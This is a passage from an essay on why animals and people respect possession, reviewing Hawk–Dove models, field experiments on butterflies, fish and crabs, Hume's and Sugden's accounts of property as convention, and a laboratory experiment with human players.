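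They did not think mistakes could fully explain why anti-Bourgeois is so rare. Their model also leaves out the cost of moving to a new site, such as a spider's cost of building a new web. The infinite regress depends on this cost, so the two explanations may reinforce each other in species where moving is costly.

### What tips the balance towards owners

Berger and De Silva argue that the symmetry of the Hawk–Dove game makes it impossible to explain the absence of anti-Bourgeois satisfactorily unless owners and intruders differ in some further way, such as a higher value to the owner or an attachment to things already held. Kokko and colleagues similarly objected that earlier solutions, like the 1992 model, included some assumption that made owners more likely to win fights. Kokko had developed two of these solutions with Lesley Morrell. One relied on errors in decision-making, and the other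 on a physiological link between how animals respond to draws and to defeats.

Population feedback does not need this assumption, and a population that began with universal fighting became anti-Bourgeois in only 10 of 1,000 random cases. The infinite-regress model also works with evenly matched fighters. It gives the owner a slightly higher stake, since only a newcomer still has to settle in. That difference is too small to eliminate anti-Bourgeois in a single contest, so the result depends mostly on contests being repeated.

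The model of mistaken ownership has a subtler asymmetry, because intruders sometimes think they are owners but owners never make the opposite mistake. This is realistic for an animal that finds a temporarily empty territory. If both mistakes were equally likely, the Hawk–Dove game would be symmetrical again and mistakes would favour neither rule.

Reputation can also lead to respect for ownership. Hinsch and Komdeur ran simulations for 20,000 generations, starting with owners that never defended and intruders that were not cautious. When intruders could not respond to an owner's aggressiveness, respect for ownership evolved only if fights cost both sides very little. At higher costs, owners did not defend and theft stayed common, which resembles anti-Bourgeois. When intruders could respond, a moderate tendency to avoid aggressive owners was enough to produce strong defence and very little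 theft, even where fights were costly.

Agents that do not breed or hold territories would not face the pressures of population feedback. Agents with a reliable record of who holds what would also rarely be confused about ownership, so such confusion could do little to undermine anti-Bourgeois.

The infinite regress requires only that takeovers waste some of the resource's value and that the same agents compete repeatedly before anyone benefits from it. Software agents might compete repeatedly but lose very little in each takeover. If taking over a block of computing time used up 1% of its value, an intruder would gain by taking it unless the chance of another contest was above 99%, so Anti-Bourgeois could survive almost any amount of repetition. Agents would be more likely to respect possession of a half-finished project that a newcomer had to learn from scratch, because each change of hands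 would waste much more.

Reputation seems the easiest of these mechanisms to transfer to artificial agents, since it requires only that owners differ and that others can find out how they behave. But in Hinsch and Komdeur's model, only intruders adjust to the particular opponent they face. An animal that stays on its territory may be easier to learn about than one passing through. Among agents that could identify every opponent, an aggressive intruder could build a reputation as easily as an owner, and owners might learn to give way to it. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* also describes conditions that favour anti-Bourgeois, so its rarity among animals is weak evidence that it would be rare among artificial agents.

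## What contests between animals show

When Nick Davies began watching speckled wood butterflies in 1976, he did not yet know Maynard Smith and Parker's game theory paper. His question came from pied wagtails, the small birds he had studied for his doctorate. A wagtail that fed elsewhere kept returning to its territory to chase off newcomers. Davies suspected that a newcomer left undisturbed would get to know the ground, come to value it and become harder to evict. He spent a winter trying and failing to catch wagtails to test this, then turned to butterflies because they were easier to catch. He found the opposite in butterflies, and this result became the main evidence that animals use possession as a pure convention.

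### The speckled wood butterfly

Davies worked for about five weeks and marked several hundred males with felt-tip pen. He first had to establish that the brief spiral flights between males were contests, because some biologists thought the butterflies were only spacing themselves out. He removed the owners of sunlit patches, and each time a male from the canopy settled on the patch and began to defend it. Other males evidently wanted the patches, and the owners had been keeping them out.

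Davies then released the original owner after a newcomer had settled. The newcomer won every time, Davies told Sridhar, even if the original owner had held the patch for hours and the newcomer for only a minute or two. A lasting difference in strength could hardly explain such a quick reversal. To check that captivity had not weakened the males, Davies released some of them onto empty patches, and all quickly took possession again. This showed that the males still wanted a patch, but it did not test whether they could still fight for one.

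In another experiment, Davies managed five times to slip a second male onto an occupied patch without the owner noticing. When the two males met, they fought far harder than usual, as the convention view predicts when each animal takes itself to be the owner. But five trials are few, and Davies forgot to record who won. The males might also have fought harder because two males that had basked in the same patch were unusually well matched.

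Within a few years, observations of the same species in Sweden had contradicted Davies's main result. *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly* (Wickman and Wiklund, 1983) describes 17 occasions on which an owner left its patch for a few minutes, returned to find a newcomer there and won the patch back. These owners had left without being handled by a researcher, so the time Davies's butterflies spent in the net may have affected the earlier result.

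Wickman and Wiklund also filmed the fights and found that some lasted much longer than the few seconds Davies had seen. Fights averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days of the season but 10 seconds after a week. The researchers suggested that sunlit patches matter most for meeting females in cool weather, so a patch loses value as the season warms up. Davies had worked during an exceptionally sunny English summer, and most of his canopy males eventually got a patch. He now thinks intruders gave up quickly because another patch would soon come free.

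In 1998, Stutt and Willmer proposed that the reversals happened because the warmer male wins. Butterflies warm up as they bask, so Davies's original owners could have cooled down in the net while the newcomers warmed up in the sun. Each new holder would gain this advantage within minutes, and the result would look exactly like a convention. Davies had dismissed a difference in temperature because the canopy was sunny too.

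Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, tested both explanations in experiments on two populations that differed in appearance. They rejected both because original owners could take a patch back from a newcomer and differences in body temperature did not explain who won. They concluded that some males are more aggressive by nature and accumulate as owners, much as strong animals do in Parker's argument. Each victory then makes the next one more likely. Evidence from other species supports this last step, and *Winner and loser effects*, a meta-analysis, describes how winners of aggressive contests tend to win again and losers to lose again.

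Later experiments partly fit this account. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* (2019) reports contests between males that had never fought over a territory. More active and exploratory males were more likely to win, while age and body form had little influence. Neither male was clearly the owner, so the result is better evidence about which males become owners than about why owners keep winning. Experience also affects motivation. Leimar and McNamara describe an experiment in a large outdoor cage, where males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer in contests over it and were more likely to win.

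The butterflies may not even be competing in the way the models assume. Takeuchi (2016) points out in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?* that butterflies have no weapons and that nobody has measured how much a spiral flight harms the loser. Males may also be unable to tell the sex of another butterfly in flight. Takeuchi argues that each male chases the other in case it is a receptive female, and leaves once this seems too unlikely. If so, the Hawk–Dove game would be the wrong model, because neither male is threatening the other.

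A 2026 paper, *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies*, uses a similar idea to suggest why speckled wood males that researchers had marked with a red dot won more contests than males with a green dot. If red makes a male less attractive as a mate, an opponent will break off the chase sooner, and the red male will appear to have won. Davies had marked his butterflies in several colours and told Sridhar that he should have checked whether the colour mattered. Better evidence for mistaken courtship comes from black swallowtails. Males that researchers had coloured like females were less successful in contests, and flights involving them lasted longer.

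Davies now believes that he accepted the convention explanation too quickly and that ownership usually goes with a real difference in fighting ability. According to *Male speckled wood butterflies fighting*, an Oxford University Press video that accompanies a textbook, the claim that the resident always wins has been rejected. The butterfly is therefore no longer evidence for the convention view, although biologists still disagree about what its contests are.

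### Giving newcomers time to settle

Davies's original idea about wagtails turned out to be right for great tits. In a study published in 1982, John Krebs removed male great tits from their territories and let newcomers stay for different lengths of time before he released the original owners. The longer a newcomer had stayed, the harder it was to displace. Kokko and colleagues cite this study and one of European robins by Tobias (1997) as evidence that a territory becomes more valuable to a bird the longer the bird stays there.

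This gradual effect favours the advantage view, but it does not rule out a convention. A bird that has just moved in may be unsure whether the previous owner is gone, and may take time to start behaving as the owner.

The change can be much faster in insects. *The Decision to Fight or Flee* describes submissive male crickets that became highly aggressive after occupying an artificial shelter and often defeated aggressive intruders. The effect appeared after two minutes, peaked after 15 and faded within about 15 minutes of the shelter's removal. Shelters made of wire or with a transparent roof had less effect, and darkness alone had none. Possession must change the cricket's motivation, since the same animal gives way before it has a shelter and fights once it has one. The experiment does not show why this response evolved. A burrow protects a male and attracts females, so the cricket may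 be responding to the shelter's value.

The experiment with two owners occurs naturally in the evening brown butterfly, because newcomers perch in an occupied site until the resident finds them. Kemp (2003) reports in *Twilight fighting in the evening brown butterfly* that residents won 77% of contests, but that newcomers were more aggressive the longer they had gone undetected. Winners also tended to be younger than losers, so residence was not the only influence on who won.

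Owners may keep their advantage even after losing physical control. In *Territorial Behavior and Dominance in Some Heliconiine Butterflies*, Benson, Haddad and Zikan describe marked males in Brazil that returned each day to patrol the same sunny corridors for one to three hours. The established residents of two species won all 149 fights the researchers saw. Vagrant males usually took over an empty territory within about 20 minutes, but returning residents could evict them. These evictions show that possession at the moment of the contest was not enough to win, which the 149 victories alone would not have revealed.

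Wild cichlid fish gave nearly the opposite result. In *Motivation but not body size influences territorial contest dynamics*, O'Connor, Reddon and colleagues (2015) studied *Neolamprologus pulcher*, whose breeding males hold permanent territories on the bed of Lake Tanganyika. Divers caught a breeding male and kept him in a covered bucket a few metres from his territory for about 4.5 or 20 hours. In most trials, another large male moved in. The divers then put the original owner in a transparent box on the territory for ten minutes so he could get his bearings before they released him.

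Returning owners and newcomers fought in 32 trials, and the newcomers won 24. The two males were almost the same length on average, 62.0 and 61.3 millimetres, and the difference in size did not predict who won. After the longer absence, newcomers were more aggressive and fights lasted longer. But newcomers won 9 of 11 fights after the long absence and 15 of 21 after the short one, a difference too small to be evidence that the extra time helped them win.

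These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest versions of the advantage view. The original owner had presumably known the territory for much longer than the newcomer, yet he usually lost. Males with only one territory were more aggressive than males with several, so the stake still influenced how hard they fought. Captivity is again the main alternative explanation. O'Connor and colleagues also note that the long absences all ended in the morning and the short ones in the afternoon, so the time of day may have affected aggression.

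The study also gives a reason for caution about laboratory contests, which make up much of the evidence. Earlier aquarium fights in this species lasted almost ten minutes on average, compared with about two in the lake, and involved about a fifth as many physical attacks per minute. A fish in a tank cannot leave, so its contests may be more about rank than about who keeps a territory.

### Separating the possible advantages

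Removals change several things at once, including who knows the territory and who is in the better position. Fayed, Jennions and Backwell, in *What factors contribute to an ownership advantage?*, estimated such influences separately in a fiddler crab, *Uca mjoebergi*, whose males defend burrows. Owners won 92% of natural fights. The researchers expressed each influence as a correlation, r, which is 0 for no effect and 1 for a perfect one:

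- owners being better fighters by nature: r = 0.02;
- the owner's knowledge of the food on its territory: r = 0.18;
- the owner's established relations with its neighbours: r = 0.29.

The near-zero figure is evidence against the idea that owners in this species win because strong animals accumulate among them. O'Connor and colleagues cite the same work for the claim that owners also have a better physical position. Holding the burrow can therefore give an owner several modest advantages even if it isn't the stronger animal. A newcomer that took the burrow would gain the position at once but would need time to learn about the food and come to terms with the neighbours.

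Relative size often determines how far ownership matters. In 1988, Hammerstein and Susan Riechert published an analysis of territorial contests in two populations of the funnel-web spider *Agelenopsis aperta*. Kokko and colleagues cite it as evidence that differences in payoffs go with differences in behaviour, and they record that owners win only if the two spiders are close in size. More than a dozen entries in their survey show the same pattern, including those for hermit crabs, sticklebacks and red squirrels.

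Both main explanations can account for this pattern. A small advantage from holding the territory would decide contests between equals but make no difference against a much larger intruder. In Hammerstein's model, a convention also fails if the intruder is strong enough. Pure convention explains the pattern less well, because it would let a smaller owner win as easily as a larger one.

Owners can also have an advantage in contests over movable objects. *Contests over reproductive resources in female roller beetles* (2017) describes fights between females over the balls of food they feed to their young. Owners were more likely to win, as were larger females. Owning a ball does not bring knowledge of a site or settled neighbours, so those advantages cannot explain every case in which owners tend to win. An owner may still know the ball's value better than an intruder does.

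Hamadryas baboons provide a more direct test of why rivals hold back. Kummer's experiment, in which the winner changed when two males swapped roles, left open whether the owner had more at stake. Further experiments, on a colony of six males and six females, measured how much each animal preferred each possible partner. If rivals defer to an owner with more to lose, they should respect a pair more when the owner strongly prefers the female. But a rival's respect for a pair did not depend on how much either male preferred her. Middle- and low-ranking rivals were, however, more likely to respect a pair if the female preferred the owner.

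One plausible reason is that a rival would have difficulty keeping a female who prefers her present partner, so taking her over would be worth less to him. Baboons therefore seem to respond to possession, but some also consider what they could gain by ignoring it. They may also respect possession of objects, since Sigg and Falett (1985) reported that a baboon can hold an object without being challenged.

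Across species, ownership and fighting ability usually both matter. Kokko and colleagues' survey has roughly 100 entries for studies that examined both. About 60 found some effect of each, about 20 found an effect of ownership but not of fighting ability, and about 20 found the reverse. These counts are a rough guide, because a small study can easily miss a real effect and the survey counts results without combining effect sizes. Most studies that compared the two factors concluded that fighting ability mattered more.

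The survey also shows that the strongest effects of ownership appear mostly between animals of similar size, in species where strong individuals accumulate as owners, and where holding the resource makes an animal a better fighter. In Takeuchi's review of butterflies, no single trait distinguishes owners from intruders. Owners are larger in some species, smaller in one and no different in others, and the findings for age, flight muscle and fat reserves are equally mixed.

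The evidence supports Leimar and McNamara's view that owners win mainly because of greater ability or motivation, insofar as every well-studied case includes some such advantage. There is weaker evidence that the advantage is large enough to explain why owners win. In the fiddler crabs, for example, the measured effects of food knowledge and neighbours were small to moderate, but owners won more than nine fights in ten.

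### Fights that never start

Most of these studies count who wins a fight. But an intruder that respects possession retreats without fighting, so a sample of fights leaves out the behaviour that the convention view is about. Kokko and colleagues' main example is George Turner's 1994 study of the Mozambique mouthbrooder, another cichlid. Turner analysed only the contests that turned into fights and excluded the 95% in which the intruder simply retreated. Even if owners had won only half of the fights, they would have kept their territories in 97.5% of all contests.

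For the wild cichlids in Lake Tanganyika, the newcomers' success rate depends on which trials are counted. Newcomers won 75% of the 32 trials that ended in a fight. In another 32, the original owner fled without engaging the newcomer, and O'Connor and colleagues excluded these because handling might have frightened the fish. Including them raises the newcomers' success to 87.5%, after both short and long absences. In 13 other trials no newcomer had arrived, and the original owner could return without conflict. Handling therefore did not generally drive the fish from their territories, though it may still have made them less willing to fight.

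An intruder's retreat does not always show respect for ownership. As Grafen pointed out, an animal that leaves as soon as it meets an owner may only have been looking for a vacant territory. Researchers therefore need to know both who kept the territory and how willing the intruder was to fight, which Kokko and colleagues call its motivation.

They propose measuring both against differences in strength. Researchers would stage or observe contests between animals of many sizes and fit a curve, known as a logistic regression, to the results:

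ln[P/(1 − P)] = a + bd

Here P is the probability that the intruder wins, d is the intruder's advantage in strength, and a and b are estimated from the data. If the contestants were equally strong (d = 0) and there were no prior-residence effect, P would be 50%. Suppose that d is the percentage by which the intruder is larger than the owner, a is −1.4 and b is 0.1. An equally large intruder then wins about 20% of contests, so the prior-residence effect is 30 percentage points. The intruder would have to be 14% larger than the owner to have an even chance.

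A second curve would show how the intruder's willingness to fight changes with its relative strength. Researchers can measure willingness by who starts the fight or, better where practical, by how long an animal persists when matched against an opponent it cannot beat. Kokko and colleagues expect ownership to affect willingness more than outcome, because even strong intruders may avoid challenging an owner.

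Some results already fit this expectation. Umbers, Osborne and Keogh (2012), in *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome*, varied size and residence in contests between tawny dragons, an Australian lizard. Size, residence and starting the fight all helped predict the winner, but residence best predicted which lizard started it. Kokko and colleagues cite similar findings for other animals. In two species of crayfish, owners start most conflicts even when they are smaller, and in freshwater angelfish, owners attack more often whatever their size.

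The distinction also changes the interpretation of the speckled wood butterfly, the species that made respect for ownership famous. In Kemp and Wiklund's experiments, contests always began immediately, so intruders showed no sign of being less willing to fight. Kokko and colleagues therefore suggest that the species may be at the no-respect equilibrium in their model, with owners winning because the stronger or more aggressive males have accumulated among them.

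Their method still cannot identify a convention by itself. If an intruder is less willing to fight an owner of equal strength, it may be following a rule about possession, or the owner may simply value the territory more. Telling these explanations apart requires contestants that are equally strong and value the resource equally, but holding a resource tends to change how much the holder values it. Researchers are most likely to find such contestants just after a newcomer takes over, before it has learned anything about the territory. Davies tested contests at that stage, but he used males that had just been released from a net.

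## Hume's account of property as a convention

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the philosopher David Hume argued that people leave each other's possessions alone because each expects the others to do the same, and that this needs no promise or ruler. His account of human property, published in 1740, closely resembles Maynard Smith's later explanation of contests between animals, although Hume thought animals were incapable of property.

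The two main alternatives to Hume's account were John Locke's view that people come to own things by mixing their labour with them, and Jeremy Bentham's later view that there was no property before there was law. Crawford (2022), in *Property as Emergent Order*, prefers Hume's account to Locke's. Locke has to explain why one person's labour should oblige everyone else to keep away, whereas Hume only has to explain why keeping away is in their interest.

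### Why people leave possessions alone

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume distinguishes three kinds of goods. Nobody can take away another person's peace of mind. An attacker can damage someone's body but gains nothing by it. Only external possessions can pass to another person undamaged, and there are never enough of them to satisfy everyone.

Hume thought philosophers had exaggerated human selfishness, since most people who have families spend most of their money on their families. But people who care most about their own families will compete on their behalf, so limited generosity causes conflict almost as surely as selfishness does. If every good were as plentiful as air, or if people cared about strangers as much as they do about themselves, nobody would need property.

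Hume called the remedy a convention. Each person sees that leaving others' goods alone is in their interest, provided the others do likewise. He compared this to two men rowing a boat, who pull together although neither has promised to. He thought the convention could not be founded on a promise, because promises themselves depend on a convention. The rule develops slowly as people experience the trouble caused by breaking it, and the same experience makes them confident that others will keep it. Hume thought languages and money developed the same way.

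Single acts of respect for property can do harm. Someone who returns a fortune to a miser, for example, may become poorer without benefiting the public. Hume argued that everyone still gains from the practice as a whole, because society would collapse without it. In a large society, people easily lose sight of this when they could profit from a theft. But they disapprove of thefts by others because they sympathise with the victims. Upbringing and concern for reputation strengthen this disapproval. In Hume's account, self-interest therefore establishes the rule, and sympathy makes it a moral one.

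The rowing example leaves out part of the problem, because the rowers want the same outcome but two people competing for a field do not. Crawford's example of two drivers who reach a junction together is closer. If only one brakes, that driver gets 3 and the other gets 5. If both brake, neither gets anything, and if neither brakes, each loses 10. Both want to avoid a crash, but each would rather the other braked. The Hawk–Dove game has the same structure when V is below C.

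The Prisoner's Dilemma is a harder case. Each person does better by taking from the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither took anything. A convention could not sustain itself in a single such encounter. Crawford argues that disputes over possessions are usually closer to Hawk–Dove, because even a weak owner can be dangerous. If so, an intruder has reason to retreat from a determined owner even without expecting the same treatment in return.

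### Hume's rules for who gets what

An agreement to leave possessions alone does not determine whose they are. Hume, in *Of the rules, which determine property*, rejects the idea of giving each thing to the person it would suit best, because several people might have an equally good case and they would never stop arguing. He describes five rules that avoid such judgements:

- **Present possession:** when a society first forms, everyone keeps what they already have.
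- **Occupation:** after that, a thing without an owner belongs to the first person who takes possession of it.
- **Prescription:** long possession gives a title when time has obscured who came first.
- **Accession:** whatever is closely connected with a person's property, such as the fruit in their garden, belongs to them too.
- **Succession:** children inherit from their parents.

The first rule applies only at the beginning. If it continued to apply, thieves would own whatever they had stolen. Hume's system therefore differs from the Bourgeois strategy, which treats the current holder of a resource as its owner.

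Hume accepted that most of the rules of property serve the public interest, but he suspected that the imagination chiefly determines what they are. When two things are closely connected, the mind likes to add a further connection. Someone who holds a thing is already connected with it, so ownership seems a natural addition. Hume saw the same love of order in the way people arrange books in a library. In another of his examples, a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard quarrel over bottles of Rhenish, Burgundy and port. An umpire who wanted to seem impartial would give each man the wine of his own country, with the port going to the Spaniard.

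Schlicht (1995), in *Hume's Counterpoint*, treats public utility and imagination as separate lines of argument. They are compatible if utility explains why people need some rule and imagination explains why they settle on a particular one.

### Lewis, Schelling and Sugden

The philosopher David Lewis turned Hume's idea into a formal definition in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, a regularity in behaviour is a convention if almost everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as they do, although a different regularity could have served. Herrmann and Skyrms recount Lewis's example from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system cut off local calls after three minutes. To resume the conversation, one person had to call back while the other waited. By convention, the original caller called back, but Lewis noted that a rule assigning this to the other person,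 or to the older of the two, would have worked just as well.

Lewis took his explanation of how people settle on one option from the economist Thomas Schelling. In 1960, Schelling reported asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Other places and times would have worked equally well, but these stood out, or were "salient".

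The economist Robert Sugden combined these ideas with Maynard Smith's game in a 1986 book, *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*. In the second edition's chapter *Property*, Sugden (2005) asks whether Hume could be right that rules of property evolve among self-interested people without any law. In his version, people learn from experience and imitate what works, so strategies can spread without differences in numbers of offspring.

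Krier (2008), in *The Evolution of Property Rights*, sets out Sugden's reasons for thinking that people would settle disputes by possession rather than by need, wealth or looks. Like Hume, Sugden thought it natural to assign a thing to someone who already has a relation to it. Possession is also usually obvious and hard to fake. It often results from earlier work, which people tend to think deserves a reward, and humans may share an innate sense of possession with other animals.

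The Hawk–Dove game shows why a convention should depend on something people can judge accurately. Suppose that the disputed good is worth V = 4, that the loser of a fight suffers harm of C = 10, and that the needier person fights while the other gives way. If each person misjudges who is needier 30% of the time, someone who feels entitled to fight will face an opponent who feels the same in 42% of disputes. Fighting is worthwhile only if this figure is below V/C, or 40%, so the rule is unstable. If the possessor fights instead, and people misjudge possession only 5% of the time, the figure is 9.5% and the rule is stable.

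A rule also has an advantage if people can apply it widely. Collins (2013), in *Spontaneous order*, quotes Sugden's argument that conventions spread by analogy. People used to "first come, first served" in queues can apply it when two cars approach a narrow bridge. Possession can likewise be used to settle disputes over a seat, a tool or a fishing spot.

The order in which people learn rules matters because even a small lead reinforces itself. Suppose that 5% of a population has begun to respect possession and 1% has begun to defer to the older person, while everyone else still fights 40% of the time. When two people meet, they average a payoff of 2 if they use the same cue but 0.75 if they use different cues, because they then often both fight. Both groups do equally well against everyone else, but those who respect possession meet each other more often, so they do slightly better overall.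 Others then have more reason to copy them, which widens the gap. A cue that people notice early can therefore become the convention even if a later one would have worked just as well.

Herrmann and Skyrms simulated how much such a lead helps a rule spread. Their populations began with one Hawk and one Dove. Rules based on arbitrary traits, such as fighting only if one's own trait was larger than the opponent's, then appeared one at a time. Among runs in which one rule came to cover more than three-quarters of the population, that rule was the first to appear in 59% and the third or later in 21%. Many populations had no dominant rule. In a separate set of runs, one had taken over in only 26% of populations after 600 rounds. An early start therefore helps but is far from decisive. However, the simulation made every trait equally easy to read, so it leaves out the advantage in clarity that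 Sugden attributes to possession.

People who notice possession could still adopt a convention of letting the challenger win. On Hume's account, they favour the holder because they more easily associate a thing with the person who has it. A population can also come to respect possession if holders have slightly more at stake than challengers, as in the animal models. Herrmann and Skyrms note that Sugden reaches a similar conclusion about people who learn from experience.

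Sugden's argument also applies to resources that nobody holds yet. *Possession* (Sugden, 2005) discusses the oil and gas under the North Sea, which several states were powerful enough to fight over. They needed a division that all could accept, and an international convention broadly gave each part of the seabed to the country with the nearest coast. Hume had noted a similar rule for bays, which people regard as belonging to the surrounding country because the imagination joins the two.

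### Conflicts of interest and unfair conventions

Lewis mainly studied situations in which people's interests largely coincide. In 1995, the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf extended Lewis's definition of convention from Nash equilibria to correlated equilibria. Herrmann and Skyrms call the resulting rules correlated conventions. Oberlin's telephone rule is one, because people's choices depend on who made the original call. Respect for possession is another, even though the owner and the intruder compete for the same thing.

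A convention can be stable even if it is plainly unfair, so people may still disagree about which one to adopt. Eshel pointed out that a rule giving priority to the person with the longer thumb would prevent fights as effectively as respect for ownership. But if V = 4, the person with the longest thumb would get 4 from every dispute and the person with the shortest would get nothing. The person with the shortest thumb would prefer almost any other rule, yet could not gain by being the only one to defy it, because they would lose 3 on average by fighting.

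Respect for possession is fairer if people often change roles, but not everyone does. In the example, someone who is the owner in a fraction f of disputes gets an average payoff of 4f, while everyone would average 1.2 without any convention. Anyone who is the owner in fewer than 30% of disputes would therefore be better off without the convention.

This conflicts with Hume's claim that every individual gains, which Crawford also doubts. Hume could reply that he was comparing property with the collapse of society, which would be far worse for the poor than occasional fights. That is a reasonable defence of having some rule of property, but it does not justify any particular distribution. In *Of the transference of property by consent*, Hume admits that the rules depend heavily on chance and often give people things that do not suit them. He would remedy this by letting owners transfer their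 goods by consent, but this offers little to someone with nothing to exchange.

An unfair rule may still gain moral support. Sugden (2005) argues in *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* that a rule is likely to acquire moral force if almost everyone follows it and each follower benefits when others follow it too. Suppose again that people are owners in half their disputes. Someone who respects possession averages 2 against others who respect it, but loses 1.5 on average against people who always fight. Against people who never fight, even for their own possessions, they average 3. People who respect possession therefore benefit when others follow the rule rather than take too much, but not when others follow it rather than fail to defend what they have. This would explain why people resent thieves and not the overly generous. Someone with few possessions still loses when others steal them,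 so they have a reason to condemn theft even if the overall distribution is unfair.

### Whether possession amounts to property

In *Much of the ‘economics of property rights’ devalues property and legal rights*, Hodgson (2015) objects that accounts of this kind explain only possession. In his view, property consists of rights that a legitimate public authority recognises and can enforce. A tenant may control a house but have no right to sell it, while its owner can use it as security for a loan without living there. Hodgson accepts that custom can protect holdings in small communities with shared habits, but argues that large societies also need courts to deal with breaches and with conflicts between customs.

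Hodgson argues that this dispute is about more than words, because economists who treat property as control overlook people's willingness to obey an authority they consider legitimate and cannot explain how property supports lending.

Hume would have accepted part of this. He defined property as goods whose lasting possession is established by the laws of society, although by these laws he meant rules of justice that grow out of convention. He also recognised that human laws can change these rules, and thought law should settle cases the imagination leaves open. He was aware of the problem of scale too. Krier quotes his remark that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand people cannot.

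The disagreement is about whether property can exist before a state does. *Spontaneous Order* (Sugden, 1989) describes an unwritten rule in a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast. After a storm, the first person on a stretch of shore could gather driftwood into piles above the high-tide line. If they put two stones on top of a pile, the wood was theirs to collect later, though the claim lapsed after two more high tides. The villagers recognised this claim even though no court had created it. It is still not property by Hodgson's definition, but it outlasted physical control, which is the feature that most clearly separates property from possession.

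However, the Hawk–Dove game does not fully explain the driftwood rule. In the game, an intruder retreats because the owner is there to fight, but the owner of a pile of driftwood may be away. The rule must also depend on something else, such as reputation or the moral disapproval that Hume described, and both work best where people know each other. Hodgson's objection is therefore strongest for large societies, where a thief may never meet the owner or anyone who knows them.

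Sugden also observes that British drivers who break seat belt and even drunk-driving laws still keep left, so fear of punishment cannot be their main reason for keeping left. This is good evidence that conventions can work without enforcement, but it is weaker evidence about property, because someone who steals from an absent owner may not face the immediate danger that a driver on the wrong side of the road does.

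Krier points out a problem with explanations of property that begin with the state. They say people needed a governing authority because they could not cooperate, but people would have had to cooperate to set one up. Birch, in *How cooperation became the norm*, counts property rights and legal systems among the "chicken and egg" puzzles of human evolution and suggests that such pairs can develop together in small steps. Hodgson describes a similar process in which customs become law and laws give rise to new customs. A convention of respecting possession could be an early step in this process, even if modern property needs much more.

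### Salience among strangers

People may differ in what stands out to them. Schelling's respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, where trains to New York ran to Grand Central Station. Visitors who usually arrived by another route might have chosen differently. If salience depends on shared experience, it may fail to coordinate strangers, who can least rely on reputation or custom.

Possession is less vulnerable to this problem than most cues, because anyone can see who is holding a tool. But people can disagree about what counts as possession. Hume thought that someone who had chased a hare to exhaustion would have reason to complain if another person rushed in and seized it, but that someone reaching for an apple would have no reason to complain if another person took it first. In 1805, a New York court ruled in *Pierson v. Post* that chasing a wild animal was not enough to own it. The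 majority chose a rule based on capture because it was more certain, while the dissenting judge would have accepted pursuit with a reasonable prospect of success.

Hume found some disputes over possession impossible to decide. In a story he retells, two Greek colonies each sent a messenger to claim a deserted city. The slower messenger threw his spear into the gates before his rival arrived, and the colonies disagreed about which of them had taken possession.

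Strangers who keep dealing with each other can learn a common rule from experience, even if they begin with different ideas of what is obvious. In Herrmann and Skyrms's simulation, some populations settled on a convention even though no trait stood out at first. But many did not, and learning takes repeated encounters. A visitor to the Yorkshire village who had never heard of the driftwood rule would not have known that two stones on top of a pile of wood meant someone owned it.

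## Whether people use possession to settle contests: the experiments

Hume and Sugden both thought that people would settle disputes by possession even if no law required it. Everyday life is a poor test of this because nearly every legal system protects possession. Someone who leaves a stranger's bicycle alone may be following a convention or may fear the police. In a laboratory, researchers can let anonymous strangers compete for money without legal protection for possession, and can control what each person knows about who holds what.

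### Possession or a coloured label

Marco Fabbri, Matteo Rizzolli and Antonello Maruotti ran such an experiment with 474 people, mostly students, at a university in Rome. As they describe in *Possession is nine tenths of the law*, participants played a Hawk–Dove game over 50 tokens, worth €1, in groups of six. They played 30 rounds, each time against a random member of their group. The screen labelled the two choices A and B, and the instructions never mentioned owners, intruders or property. The payoffs in tokens were:

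| | Against Hawk | Against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −25 | 50 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 15 |

Two Doves split the prize, but each lost 10 tokens by sharing. Players who ignored their roles would end up playing Hawk seven times in twelve and earning 6.25 tokens a round by these payoffs, although the paper gives 7.5. If everyone played Bourgeois, or everyone played anti-Bourgeois, they would average 25.

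The researchers compared five ways of giving the two players different roles before each contest. The table compares behaviour in each version with the Labour version, using odds calculated from the paper's regressions. The "favoured" player is the one who got the tokens or won the hunt.

| Version | Before the contest | Odds that the favoured player fought | Odds of more pairs letting that player win |
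|---|---|---|---|
| **Labour** | Whoever placed more on-screen sliders correctly in a minute got the tokens | 1 | 1 |
| **Treasure hunt** | Whoever first found a code behind one of 25 squares got the tokens | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| **Earned colour** | The winner of the same hunt got a colour, and nobody held the tokens | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| **Gift** | The computer gave the tokens to one player at random | 0.61 | 0.68 |
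| **Random colour** | The computer made one player red and the other blue | 0.58 | 0.53 |

In every version except random colour, favoured players fought more often than their opponents, so the groups moved towards the Bourgeois rule. Possession never produced an anti-Bourgeois convention, though individual pairs sometimes ended with the intruder taking the tokens, more often after a gift than after a treasure hunt.

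Random colours mostly failed to produce a convention, and only one of the 15 groups settled on a clear pattern. For these groups, the researchers treated the colour that won more contests in the first ten rounds as the favoured one. That choice makes the groups look more orderly than they were, so the table probably understates the difference between possession and a random colour.

The biological explanations for the rarity of anti-Bourgeois cannot account for this result. Nobody died or waited for a vacancy, a new prize appeared in every round, owners were no stronger than intruders, and all players knew their roles. The results also count against an explanation based on the endowment effect, the tendency to demand more to give up a thing than one would pay to get it. Winners in the earned-colour version held no tokens to become attached to, yet their groups coordinated about as well as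 those in which the winner held the tokens. Earning the role mattered more than holding the prize, since an earned colour produced significantly more coordination than tokens received as a gift.

Luck and merit led to different results mainly because owners who had received their tokens by chance were less willing to defend them than owners who had earned them. Intruders fought about equally often in both cases. The lucky owners may have felt less entitled to the tokens, or doubted that others would respect a claim based on luck.

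Intruders deferred even though earned possession could be quite unequal. A player who was good at the slider task could win it round after round. Given the payoffs above, anyone who held the tokens in fewer than one round in eight would have been better off if everybody ignored possession, but could not gain by being the only one to ignore it.

### Separating without a visible cue

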